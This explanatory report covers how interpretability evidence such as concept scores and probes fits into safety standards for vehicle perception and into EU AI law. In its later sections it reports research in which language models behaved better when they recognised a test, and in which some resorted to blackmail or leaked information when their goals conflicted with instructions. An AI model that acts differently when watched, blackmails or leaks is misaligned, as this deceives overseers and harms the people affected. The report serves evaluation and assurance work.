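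ISO lists PAS 8800 as due for revision and added a successor series to its work programme on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to contain requirements for any AI technology, and later parts are to add detail for specific methods such as machine learning. Any firm rules about interpretability would probably appear in those later parts. A separate technical report, listed in DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, has been in preparation since June 2026.

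### A stop-sign detector, from requirements to tests

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives an example of such an argument. The example, which the British standards body BSI published, covers a network that finds road signs in images from a car's camera. It goes through the process once, in simplified form, and builds an argument in five parts, which make roughly the following claims.

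| Claim | Main evidence | Does the evidence look inside the network? |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements reflect what the car needs | Analysis of speed, braking and tolerable misses | No |
| The network's performance targets are strict enough to meet those requirements | Calculations that relate measurements in the picture to distances on the road | No |
| The data suit the task | Checks of relevance, labels, balance and coverage | No |
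| The developers chose a suitable model | Internal test results and a development log | No |
| The chosen model meets its targets | Independent test pictures and a robustness analysis | Only to work out how the output responds to haze |

The network has to detect a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres, and locate it to within 1.2 metres of its true position. Another requirement, on its most natural reading, allows the network to report a non-existent stop sign in at most 1% of frames. At 30 frames per second, that would allow 18 false detections a minute, so the car's decision software has to combine several frames before it acts.

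Combining frames also helps with missed signs, but only if the misses are spread across different signs. If each frame were an independent trial with a 5% chance of a miss, the network would miss the same sign ten times in a row about once in ten trillion attempts. But a detector would have the same 5% miss rate if it found 95 out of 100 stop signs in every frame and missed the other five in every frame, and the car would then drive past those five. Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, so the developers would have to show that the misses do not share a cause. Concept analysis could help by suggesting what the missed signs have in common, perhaps faded paint or an unusual background.

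The developers translate the requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes match the signs. The target must also hold across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and sign damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. Hawkins asks for data on every viable combination, but the dataset has only about 52,000 images, or roughly 30 per combination before they are divided among 43 classes of sign. The developers fill some of the gaps with synthetic fog, glare and rain.

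The developers start training with weights from a system for an autonomous truck, so a concept that an analyst later finds in the network could be left over from the truck system. They train many candidates and choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections.

For verification, people who were not involved in development assemble new pictures, with extra examples of extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The DeepCert method then measures how much haze the chosen model can tolerate. The model still reaches 0.90 at a haze setting of 0.5. A certifier would want to know what 0.5 means in metres of visibility and how closely artificial haze resembles fog.

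DeepCert provides evidence from both formal verification and tests. Formal verification uses the network's weights, but the result here concerns the network's output. The example does not identify the concepts the network uses to recognise a stop sign.

### Where a concept-level finding would fit

Haze tests would not reveal one gap in the example. The pictures come from Germany, but the car is meant for the UK. The developers check that the cameras are comparable and remove signs that do not exist on UK roads, but the example does not mention that Germans drive on the right. Most signs in the pictures are presumably on the right of the road, next to a kerb and perhaps a parked car. A network that had learned to rely on those surroundings might do worse when the sign is on the left.

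An analyst could calculate a TCAV score for "right-hand kerb". If the score were high, an engineer could mirror the pictures, paste the original signs back in so that "STOP" still reads correctly, and count how many signs the network misses. Cutting out signs and pasting them back into unmirrored pictures would show whether the editing itself causes misses. Recordings from UK roads would be a better test than mirrored pictures.

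Hawkins lists the requirements that PAS 8800 sets for each phase, and several leave room for this kind of work.

| Place in the process | Possible concept-level finding | What else the developers would need |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing test cases by "error guessing" | "Right-hand kerb" raises the stop-sign score | Pictures of signs on the left, and the number missed |
| Analysing the dataset for insufficiencies | The same finding, as a possible result of unbalanced data | A count of signs on each side |
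| Reporting known insufficiencies to the car's designers | The network seems weaker when the kerb is on the left | A measured miss rate, and the conditions in which it applies |
| Gaining confidence that there is no unintended functionality | "Right-hand kerb" has no effect | Controls, a measured catch rate, and tests with signs on the left |

Error guessing, which PAS 8800 adopts from ISO 26262, is the easiest place to start. Engineers choose tests based on knowledge or experience of what might go wrong. They do not have to prove that a guess is right before testing it, so a concept score of doubtful quality is good enough for suggesting tests.

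The last row is the most ambitious. PAS 8800 requires verification to provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties", as well as evidence that the system meets its requirements. The verification evidence in Hawkins's example consists of performance and robustness results, which reveal little about whether the model depends on something the test conditions never vary. A concept-level report added to this evidence would have to show that something is absent, which is what such reports do worst. The developers could use it to support an argument based on tests with signs on both sides of the road.

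PAS 8800 also explicitly allows requirements that address a possible root cause of an insufficiency. If "pavement" scored high, the pedestrian-detector company could add a requirement that the detector perform equally well on roads without pavements, and record the concept score as the reason.

### A direct warning about the middle layers

The IEC 61508 series is the general reference for safety-related electronics, and its software part dates from 2010. ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, on how AI fits into functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition of that report.

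TR 5469 divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. In theory, a network could move to Class I if people could explain its behaviour completely, and engineers could then treat it much like ordinary software.

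That is a large reward for interpretability, but TR 5469 describes this route as generally the more difficult one. Most of its advice concerns data, testing and the development process. Explanation methods come last in a list of suggested checks on whether a model's results are stable. Where a full explanation isn't achievable, the report describes a documented evaluation of how interpretable the model is, which can help developers compare models and investigators analyse a failure.

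According to one passage, an understanding of decisions extracted from the middle layers of a network "is not alone sufficient for justifying safe behaviour", because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate it. This objection clearly applies to probes and network dissection. A TCAV score takes the later layers into account, but in some networks information about pavement could bypass the chosen layer.

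The report also warns that explanations of black-box models are always incomplete, and that a system's explanation can be clear and coherent yet inaccurate. It suggests considering, among other things, whether an explanation is consistently correct, complete and reproducible. In an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, two picture collections produced almost unrelated directions for the same concepts, which suggests that many CAVs would fail on reproducibility alone.

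Under TR 5469, developers choose desirable properties, find methods that address them and then set acceptance criteria, which can form part of an assurance case. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) includes interpretability and explainability among the example properties, but its example metrics are for performance, at the level of pixels, images, sequences and datasets. A company would have to propose and justify its own criterion for interpretability, such as a minimum detection rate for planted flaws.

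TR 5469 is only a technical report, so a certifier can cite its warning as expert advice but not as a rule the company has broken. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 of the follow-up, TS 22440, will set requirements for AI in safety-related functions and for AI that helps develop and verify them. These requirements are to be used together with existing safety standards. Part 1 was still unfinished in April 2026, when the comment period closed on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a draft collection of examples.

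### A specification for explanations

In September 2025, ISO and IEC also published TS 6254, a specification on explanations titled *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*. It describes methods that can serve the aims of different groups, and the March 2025 draft lists regulators and auditors among them. The specification covers machine learning in general and is not specific to safety.

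Under verification and validation, the ISO/IEC draft's contents list has one heading for evaluating "the explainability component" and another for what explainability contributes to evaluating the system. A company could easily confuse the two. The pedestrian-detector company would do the first by running its method on detectors with planted flaws, and the second by using the method to examine the real detector. Doing them in that order makes sense because the company would then know how often the method catches flaws before it saw a favorable result.

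TS 6254 has an annex on limitations, with headings for confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion. A report that uses everyday words risks all three. A certifier who reads "leg: 0.82" may picture the detector looking at legs, but a TCAV score means far less than that. TS 6254 could give the company and its certifier common terms for discussing these risks, but describing a method does not make it acceptable evidence for a brake system.

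### Making an argument or meeting objectives

EASA's draft guidance gives applicants a list of objectives, some of them about explainability. PAS 8800 also has requirements, such as pass/fail criteria for every test case, but it lets the company decide which claims its safety argument needs and how to support them. Under PAS 8800, a concept-level report therefore has to support a claim the company has chosen to make, rather than meet a listed explainability objective.

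When certification is based on a list of objectives, a report might satisfy the one on explainability even if it hardly affects anyone's estimate of how often the system will miss a person. In a safety argument, the report counts only to the extent that some claim depends on it. An assessor can test this by removing the report and checking whether the remaining evidence supports the claim just as well. If it does, the report contributed nothing to that claim.

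This freedom also means that two assessors could weigh the same report very differently, because nobody has agreed on a minimum catch rate for concept analysis. An assessor who takes the manufacturer's evidence as correct, as two of Fresz and colleagues' interviewees described, could accept a persuasive argument built on a direction that mostly represents pavement. The manufacturer also writes the argument and may leave out an analysis that went badly.

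A standard can combine the two approaches. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case without prescribing particular technologies or a pass mark for safety. It also lists many topics and pitfalls that the safety case has to address. A similar list for concept-level evidence could require a company to disclose every concept it tested, every layer and picture set it tried, and the catch rate of its method. The company would still have to argue how much the "leg" score was worth, but it could not omit an unfavorable score for "pavement".

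## AI law and the safety reports on large language models

The European Union's AI Act applies across many industries, including ones with no AI safety standard of their own. It requires companies to document, test and explain high-risk systems, but not to provide evidence from inside a network. However, the code of practice for the most capable language models includes a model's activations among its examples of what outside evaluators might need.

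### A high-risk system under the AI Act

The Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own safety laws, but its list of high-risk uses includes safety components for managing road traffic. Suppose the pedestrian-detector company sells its detector to a city, which uses it to keep the traffic lights red for cars until everyone has crossed. An operator in a control room watches 40 crossings and can override the lights. The detector is poorly suited to this use because everyone on a crossing has left the pavement.

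The company would have to write technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain. This includes the system's general logic, the main design choices, the training data, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The company would also have to explain why its accuracy measures suit the system. The phrase closest to a concept-level finding is "the relevance of the different parameters", which is part of the design description. Nobody can describe millions of weights one by one, so the company could reasonably offer a summary by concept. That would help readers understand the design, but the test reports would still be the evidence that the detector works.

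The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for the city to state how accurate and robust the detector is, and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect this. It also covers information that helps to explain the output, "where applicable". Suppose a high score for "pavement" had led the company to test the detector on open road, where it missed 9% of people instead of 2%. The instructions would have to include this weakness, and the company could support that statement with the test results alone.

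According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, human oversight requires that the operator be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, override the system and "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools. Seth and Sankarapu object that the law sets no minimum for how faithful an explanation must be, so a saliency map could technically satisfy it.

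They are right that a minimum is missing, but the duty is fairly modest. It applies "as appropriate and proportionate" and concerns how an operator reads an output, not proof of how the network produced it. Like the drone's remote operator, someone watching 40 crossings needs a picture of what the detector found, not a TCAV score for "leg". The score might even do harm, because an operator who has read that the detector "recognises people by their body parts" may check the pictures less carefully. Article 14 also requires that operators can remain aware of this tendency to rely too much on a system.

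### Later dates and missing standards

The company has more time than the original Act allowed. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues, six days before 2 August, the original date for mandatory compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the current timetable:

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
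|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, with enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses that the Act itself lists, including the crossing detector |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules |

One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. As European Parliament Research notes, they published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

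Therefore, no harmonised standard yet covers the technical evidence for the crossing detector. Without one, the company must describe in detail how it has met each requirement. It can include a concept analysis, but it would have to justify the method from scratch.

### The most capable general-purpose models

Large language models come under a different part of the Act. *Article 55*, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, covers models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The article neither mentions nor excludes probes or activations.

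A voluntary code gives developers one way to comply. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter explain that they assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives examples of evaluation methods: question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations, studies of how much a model helps people do something, and "model organisms", which are models with a planted flaw. The list doesn't include interpretability, but these are only examples, so a developer may submit interpretability evidence or follow the list and submit none.

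The appendix on outside evaluators requires developers to have independent experts assess a model, unless it is similar in safety to one already assessed or they cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Its examples of adequate access include activations, gradients and the model's written reasoning, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). An evaluator with its own labelled examples could use that access to train probes and compute TCAV scores. According to the summary in the institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), another part of the appendix requires evaluations that minimise deception by the model during testing. An evaluator could cite both passages when asking for activations to check whether a model recognises when it is being tested.

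Access after release is narrower. For monitoring models already on the market, the European Commission lists access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safety measures, and the written reasoning of both. It does not list activations, and ordinary API access is enough. An evaluator might therefore be unable to repeat a probe result six months after release unless the developer had published the weights.

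Before release, each developer has to send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must also describe how the developer reached its decision and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These requirements are useful for assessing a probe, because a developer that relied on one would have to name conditions such as further training of the model or a kind of lie missing from the probe's training data.

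The report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples give a fair impression of a question set, but hardly any impression of a probe. If a probe flags 1% of answers, the probability that five random samples include even one flagged answer is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 0.049$$

The AI Office can ask for more samples. To check the probe, it would also need the activations, the labels and the threshold, none of which appear in inputs and outputs.

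The code gives developers less legal certainty than a harmonised standard would. European Parliament Research points out that only a standard brings the presumption of conformity, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

### A survey of 21 laws and guidelines

The EU is one of many places with new AI rules. Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 instruments, including laws, voluntary guidelines and developers' safety frameworks. Seventeen are government instruments from 13 jurisdictions, adopted since 2019. The other four, including a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, serve as comparisons.

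For each instrument, they recorded what it explicitly requires, what would have to be true of the model for that requirement to make sense, and what evidence the instrument accepts. They then estimated how much access to the model the accepted evidence assumes, on a five-step scale:

1. Behavioural: the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs.
2. Outside-the-box: the evaluator also receives documents, such as descriptions of the training data.
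3. Grey-box: the evaluator can work with some internals, such as activations or gradients.
4. White-box: the evaluator has the full weights, the training data and access to the training process.
5. State-embedded: a government body has privileged access by law.

Finally, they compared this level with the access that independent evaluators routinely have. An instrument is green if evaluators can already check its claims, amber if they could check them with better access arrangements, and red if checking them would require access that evaluators do not have at scale. In the full table, 16 instruments are amber, three are red, one is part green and part amber, and one has no colour. The three red instruments are the EU's rules for high-risk systems, California's law on frontier models (SB-53) and the vetoed bill.

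Singapore's AI Verify, the one rated partly green, combines a software toolkit with a questionnaire. It focuses on properties that outsiders can test, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs. Seth and Sankarapu consider it the best example because its claims mostly match what tests can support.

The colours are less objective than the procedure suggests. SB-53 requires developers to publish a report on how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. Seth and Sankarapu found that behavioural and documentary evidence is enough for this, which would suggest amber or even green. They coded the law red because they think the reports make sense only if developers can establish that a model has no hidden objectives. This is their reading of what the law assumes, and they don't list it among the law's explicit requirements.

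They similarly classified the EU's code as assuming only behavioural access, although its appendix gives activations and gradients as examples. Correcting this would probably leave the code amber, but the error shows how much the classifications depend on a close reading, and they had checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts. They also coloured the United Arab Emirates' strategy amber without recording any access level for it.

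The survey tested how much its judgements matter by changing the five most debatable amber ratings, and its overall conclusion still held. This is not surprising, because the survey defines the problem partly by its interpretation of what each law presupposes. It is good evidence that few governments ask for internal evidence, but much weaker evidence that governments demand claims which only internal evidence could support.

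### Minimum scores for a probe

Seth and Sankarapu want their three lines of evidence added to the access that developers already grant voluntarily. Their example is the claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons.

The probe would predict whether a prompt asks for such help. The intervention would be activation patching, which copies activations from another input to find the components that the refusal depends on. Comparing the model before and after safety training should show that the probe's direction or those components emerged during the training. The verifier would repeat all this in a secure computing environment to keep the weights secret, and within a fixed computing budget, such as one day on a single high-end chip.

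The minimum scores are the most useful part of the proposal, because they give the two sides something definite to argue about. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95. If the scores for both groups of prompts follow bell curves with the same spread, and their averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.95 gives a $d$ of about 2.33. A threshold that flags only 1% of harmless prompts also lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average, which is exactly the average for harmful prompts. The probe would therefore miss half of the harmful prompts at that setting and still pass.

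The minimum score comes from the published AUROCs of lie-detecting probes, which range from 0.96 to 0.999. When Cooney and colleagues trained models to keep secrets, the AUROC of the same type of probe fell to 0.75, so the choice of test prompts could decide whether a model passes.

For patching, disabling the identified components must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. Suppose the model refuses 98% of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between test runs. A drop to 96.5% would meet this minimum, although almost all refusals would then depend on something other than those components. Seth and Sankarapu also require refusal to fall below a threshold but do not specify its value, so the strength of this evidence would depend mainly on the value chosen.

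The comparison before and after safety training only has to show some increase, so a probe that scored 0.950 before and 0.951 after would technically satisfy the rule. A model would also normally recognise a question about weapons before any safety training, because its earlier training data included text about weapons. The comparison is more informative for the components that produce the refusal than for the probe.

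Developers could also train a model to have a neat internal representation that plays no part in its refusals, as Seth and Sankarapu themselves warn. Requiring three kinds of evidence makes this harder but does not rule it out.

Size is a more immediate obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and small-scale patching are feasible in secure environments for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching is out of reach for models with 405 billion or more. The EU presumes systemic risk for models whose training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes

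$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, which is below the limit. The first trials would therefore mostly concern models that the EU's strictest rules do not automatically cover. They could still show whether two laboratories get the same result.

### Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test

Developers publish the results of their safety tests in reports called system cards. These tests are much less useful if a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. This is a realistic concern because models have distinguished tests from real use in research cited by Seth and Sankarapu. In that research, models from several developers also resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions.

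In 2025, Anthropic looked for this problem inside its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the system card, Anthropic suppressed internal representations associated with recognising a test, and misaligned behaviour increased in some of the tests. This increase was a reason to trust the model's good test results somewhat less. Anthropic released the model, so it evidently did not require that suppression have no such effect.

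In a hypothetical evaluation, a developer gives its model 1,000 scenarios that tempt it to misbehave, and the model misbehaves in 20 (2%). In 800 of the scenarios, the model's written reasoning mentions that this may be a test, and it misbehaves in four of those (0.5%). In the other 200, it misbehaves in 16 (8%).

The rate is therefore 0.5% when the model mentions a test and 8% when it does not. If real use is more like the 200 scenarios where the model does not mention a test, the true rate is four times the headline figure of 2%. But those scenarios may also differ in other ways, such as having subtler temptations, so that the model overlooks both the test and the harm.

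Suppressing the "test" direction avoids this difficulty, because the developer can run the same 1,000 scenarios twice. Suppose the model misbehaves in 85 of them (8.5%) when the developer suppresses that direction, and in 25 when it suppresses random directions of similar strength. The two methods have different weaknesses and give similar answers, so the developer should take 8% seriously as an estimate of the misbehavior rate in real use.

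Another possible explanation is that the direction may represent suspicion in general, not only suspicion of being tested. A model that has become less suspicious will also be easier for a fraudster to deceive, even if it never considered whether it was in a test. The developer could separate the two in the same way as "leg" and "pavement", using a direction for suspicious requests in ordinary conversations.

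If misbehaviour had stayed at 2% after the suppression, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model may have gone on recognising the tests by some other route. At a minimum, the developer would have to train a new probe after the suppression. If that probe could still tell tests from ordinary conversations 90% of the time, the unchanged rate would mean very little. The developer should also try the method on models it has deliberately trained to behave well only in tests, and count how many the method exposes.

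Wrongly raising the risk estimate to 8% would create some extra safety work for the developer, while wrongly keeping it at 2% could lead the developer to release a model that behaves much worse in use than in tests. Where possible, the developer should also write more realistic scenarios and check whether misbehaviour increases.

Probes can also help to explain a failure that tests have already found. Seth and Sankarapu describe a study of models that reason in writing before they answer. A probe suggested that a model's intention to refuse a harmful request dropped sharply partway through the reasoning. A behavioural test could still find the failure, because the harmful answer that may follow is visible, although Seth and Sankarapu call the internal state entirely invisible to anyone who observes only the output. The probe indicates roughly where in the reasoning the failure began, which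 could help an engineer fix it. It would not prove that a model intends to refuse, because the probe might be responding to alarming words in the prompt.

Barez and colleagues are similarly cautious about the field as a whole. They write that it is unclear whether current internal methods are suitable and sufficient for the important failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

### What outsiders can check

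Readers of a system card can rarely repeat an internal analysis of a closed model. They would need the activations, the exact direction, the examples used to derive it and the test prompts. With only the prompts and ordinary access to the model, they could repeat the first half of the experiment on test recognition, but not the suppression step.

Professional evaluators have more access, though usually not much more. The table summarises the voluntary arrangements that Seth and Sankarapu describe for four organisations.

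| Evaluator | Typical access | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Inputs and outputs, with some internals for a subset of models | Tests of dangerous capabilities on more than 30 models in 2024 and 2025 |
| METR | Inputs and outputs, under a confidentiality agreement | The length of tasks that models can complete |
| Apollo Research | Inputs and outputs, plus documents | Tests for scheming and deception |
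| FAR.AI | Inputs and outputs, plus specially arranged access | Attempts to break through safeguards |

None of the four routinely publishes probe results that others could reproduce. They often have little time with a model before its release, and a sound probe needs new examples, controls and a second set of test data. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the lie-detecting probes and the auditing game both depended on weights, activations or datasets that independent verifiers do not get under current rules.

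An outside evaluator could still check part of a company's claim without seeing the weights. It could write 500 new scenarios, keep them secret until the test, and watch the company run them with and without the suppression. This would show whether the effect holds on prompts the company did not choose. The evaluator would still have to trust that the company was suppressing the direction it had described and testing the model it planned to release. Running the test in a secure environment that records the exact weights and code would remove most of that doubt.

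Companies that build products on someone else's model are in a weaker position, because they have to argue that their product is safe, usually without access to the model's internals. Barrett and colleagues say that these customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build into their own, but that developers do not currently supply one. For their fictional robotics company, they drew on a potential example from Google DeepMind about scheming. Feakins and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and Anthropic both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Publishing the relevant parts would therefore be a fairly natural next step. A customer could then at least see whether an argument depended on a probe, and whether the developer had tested that probe on the kind of work the customer had in mind.
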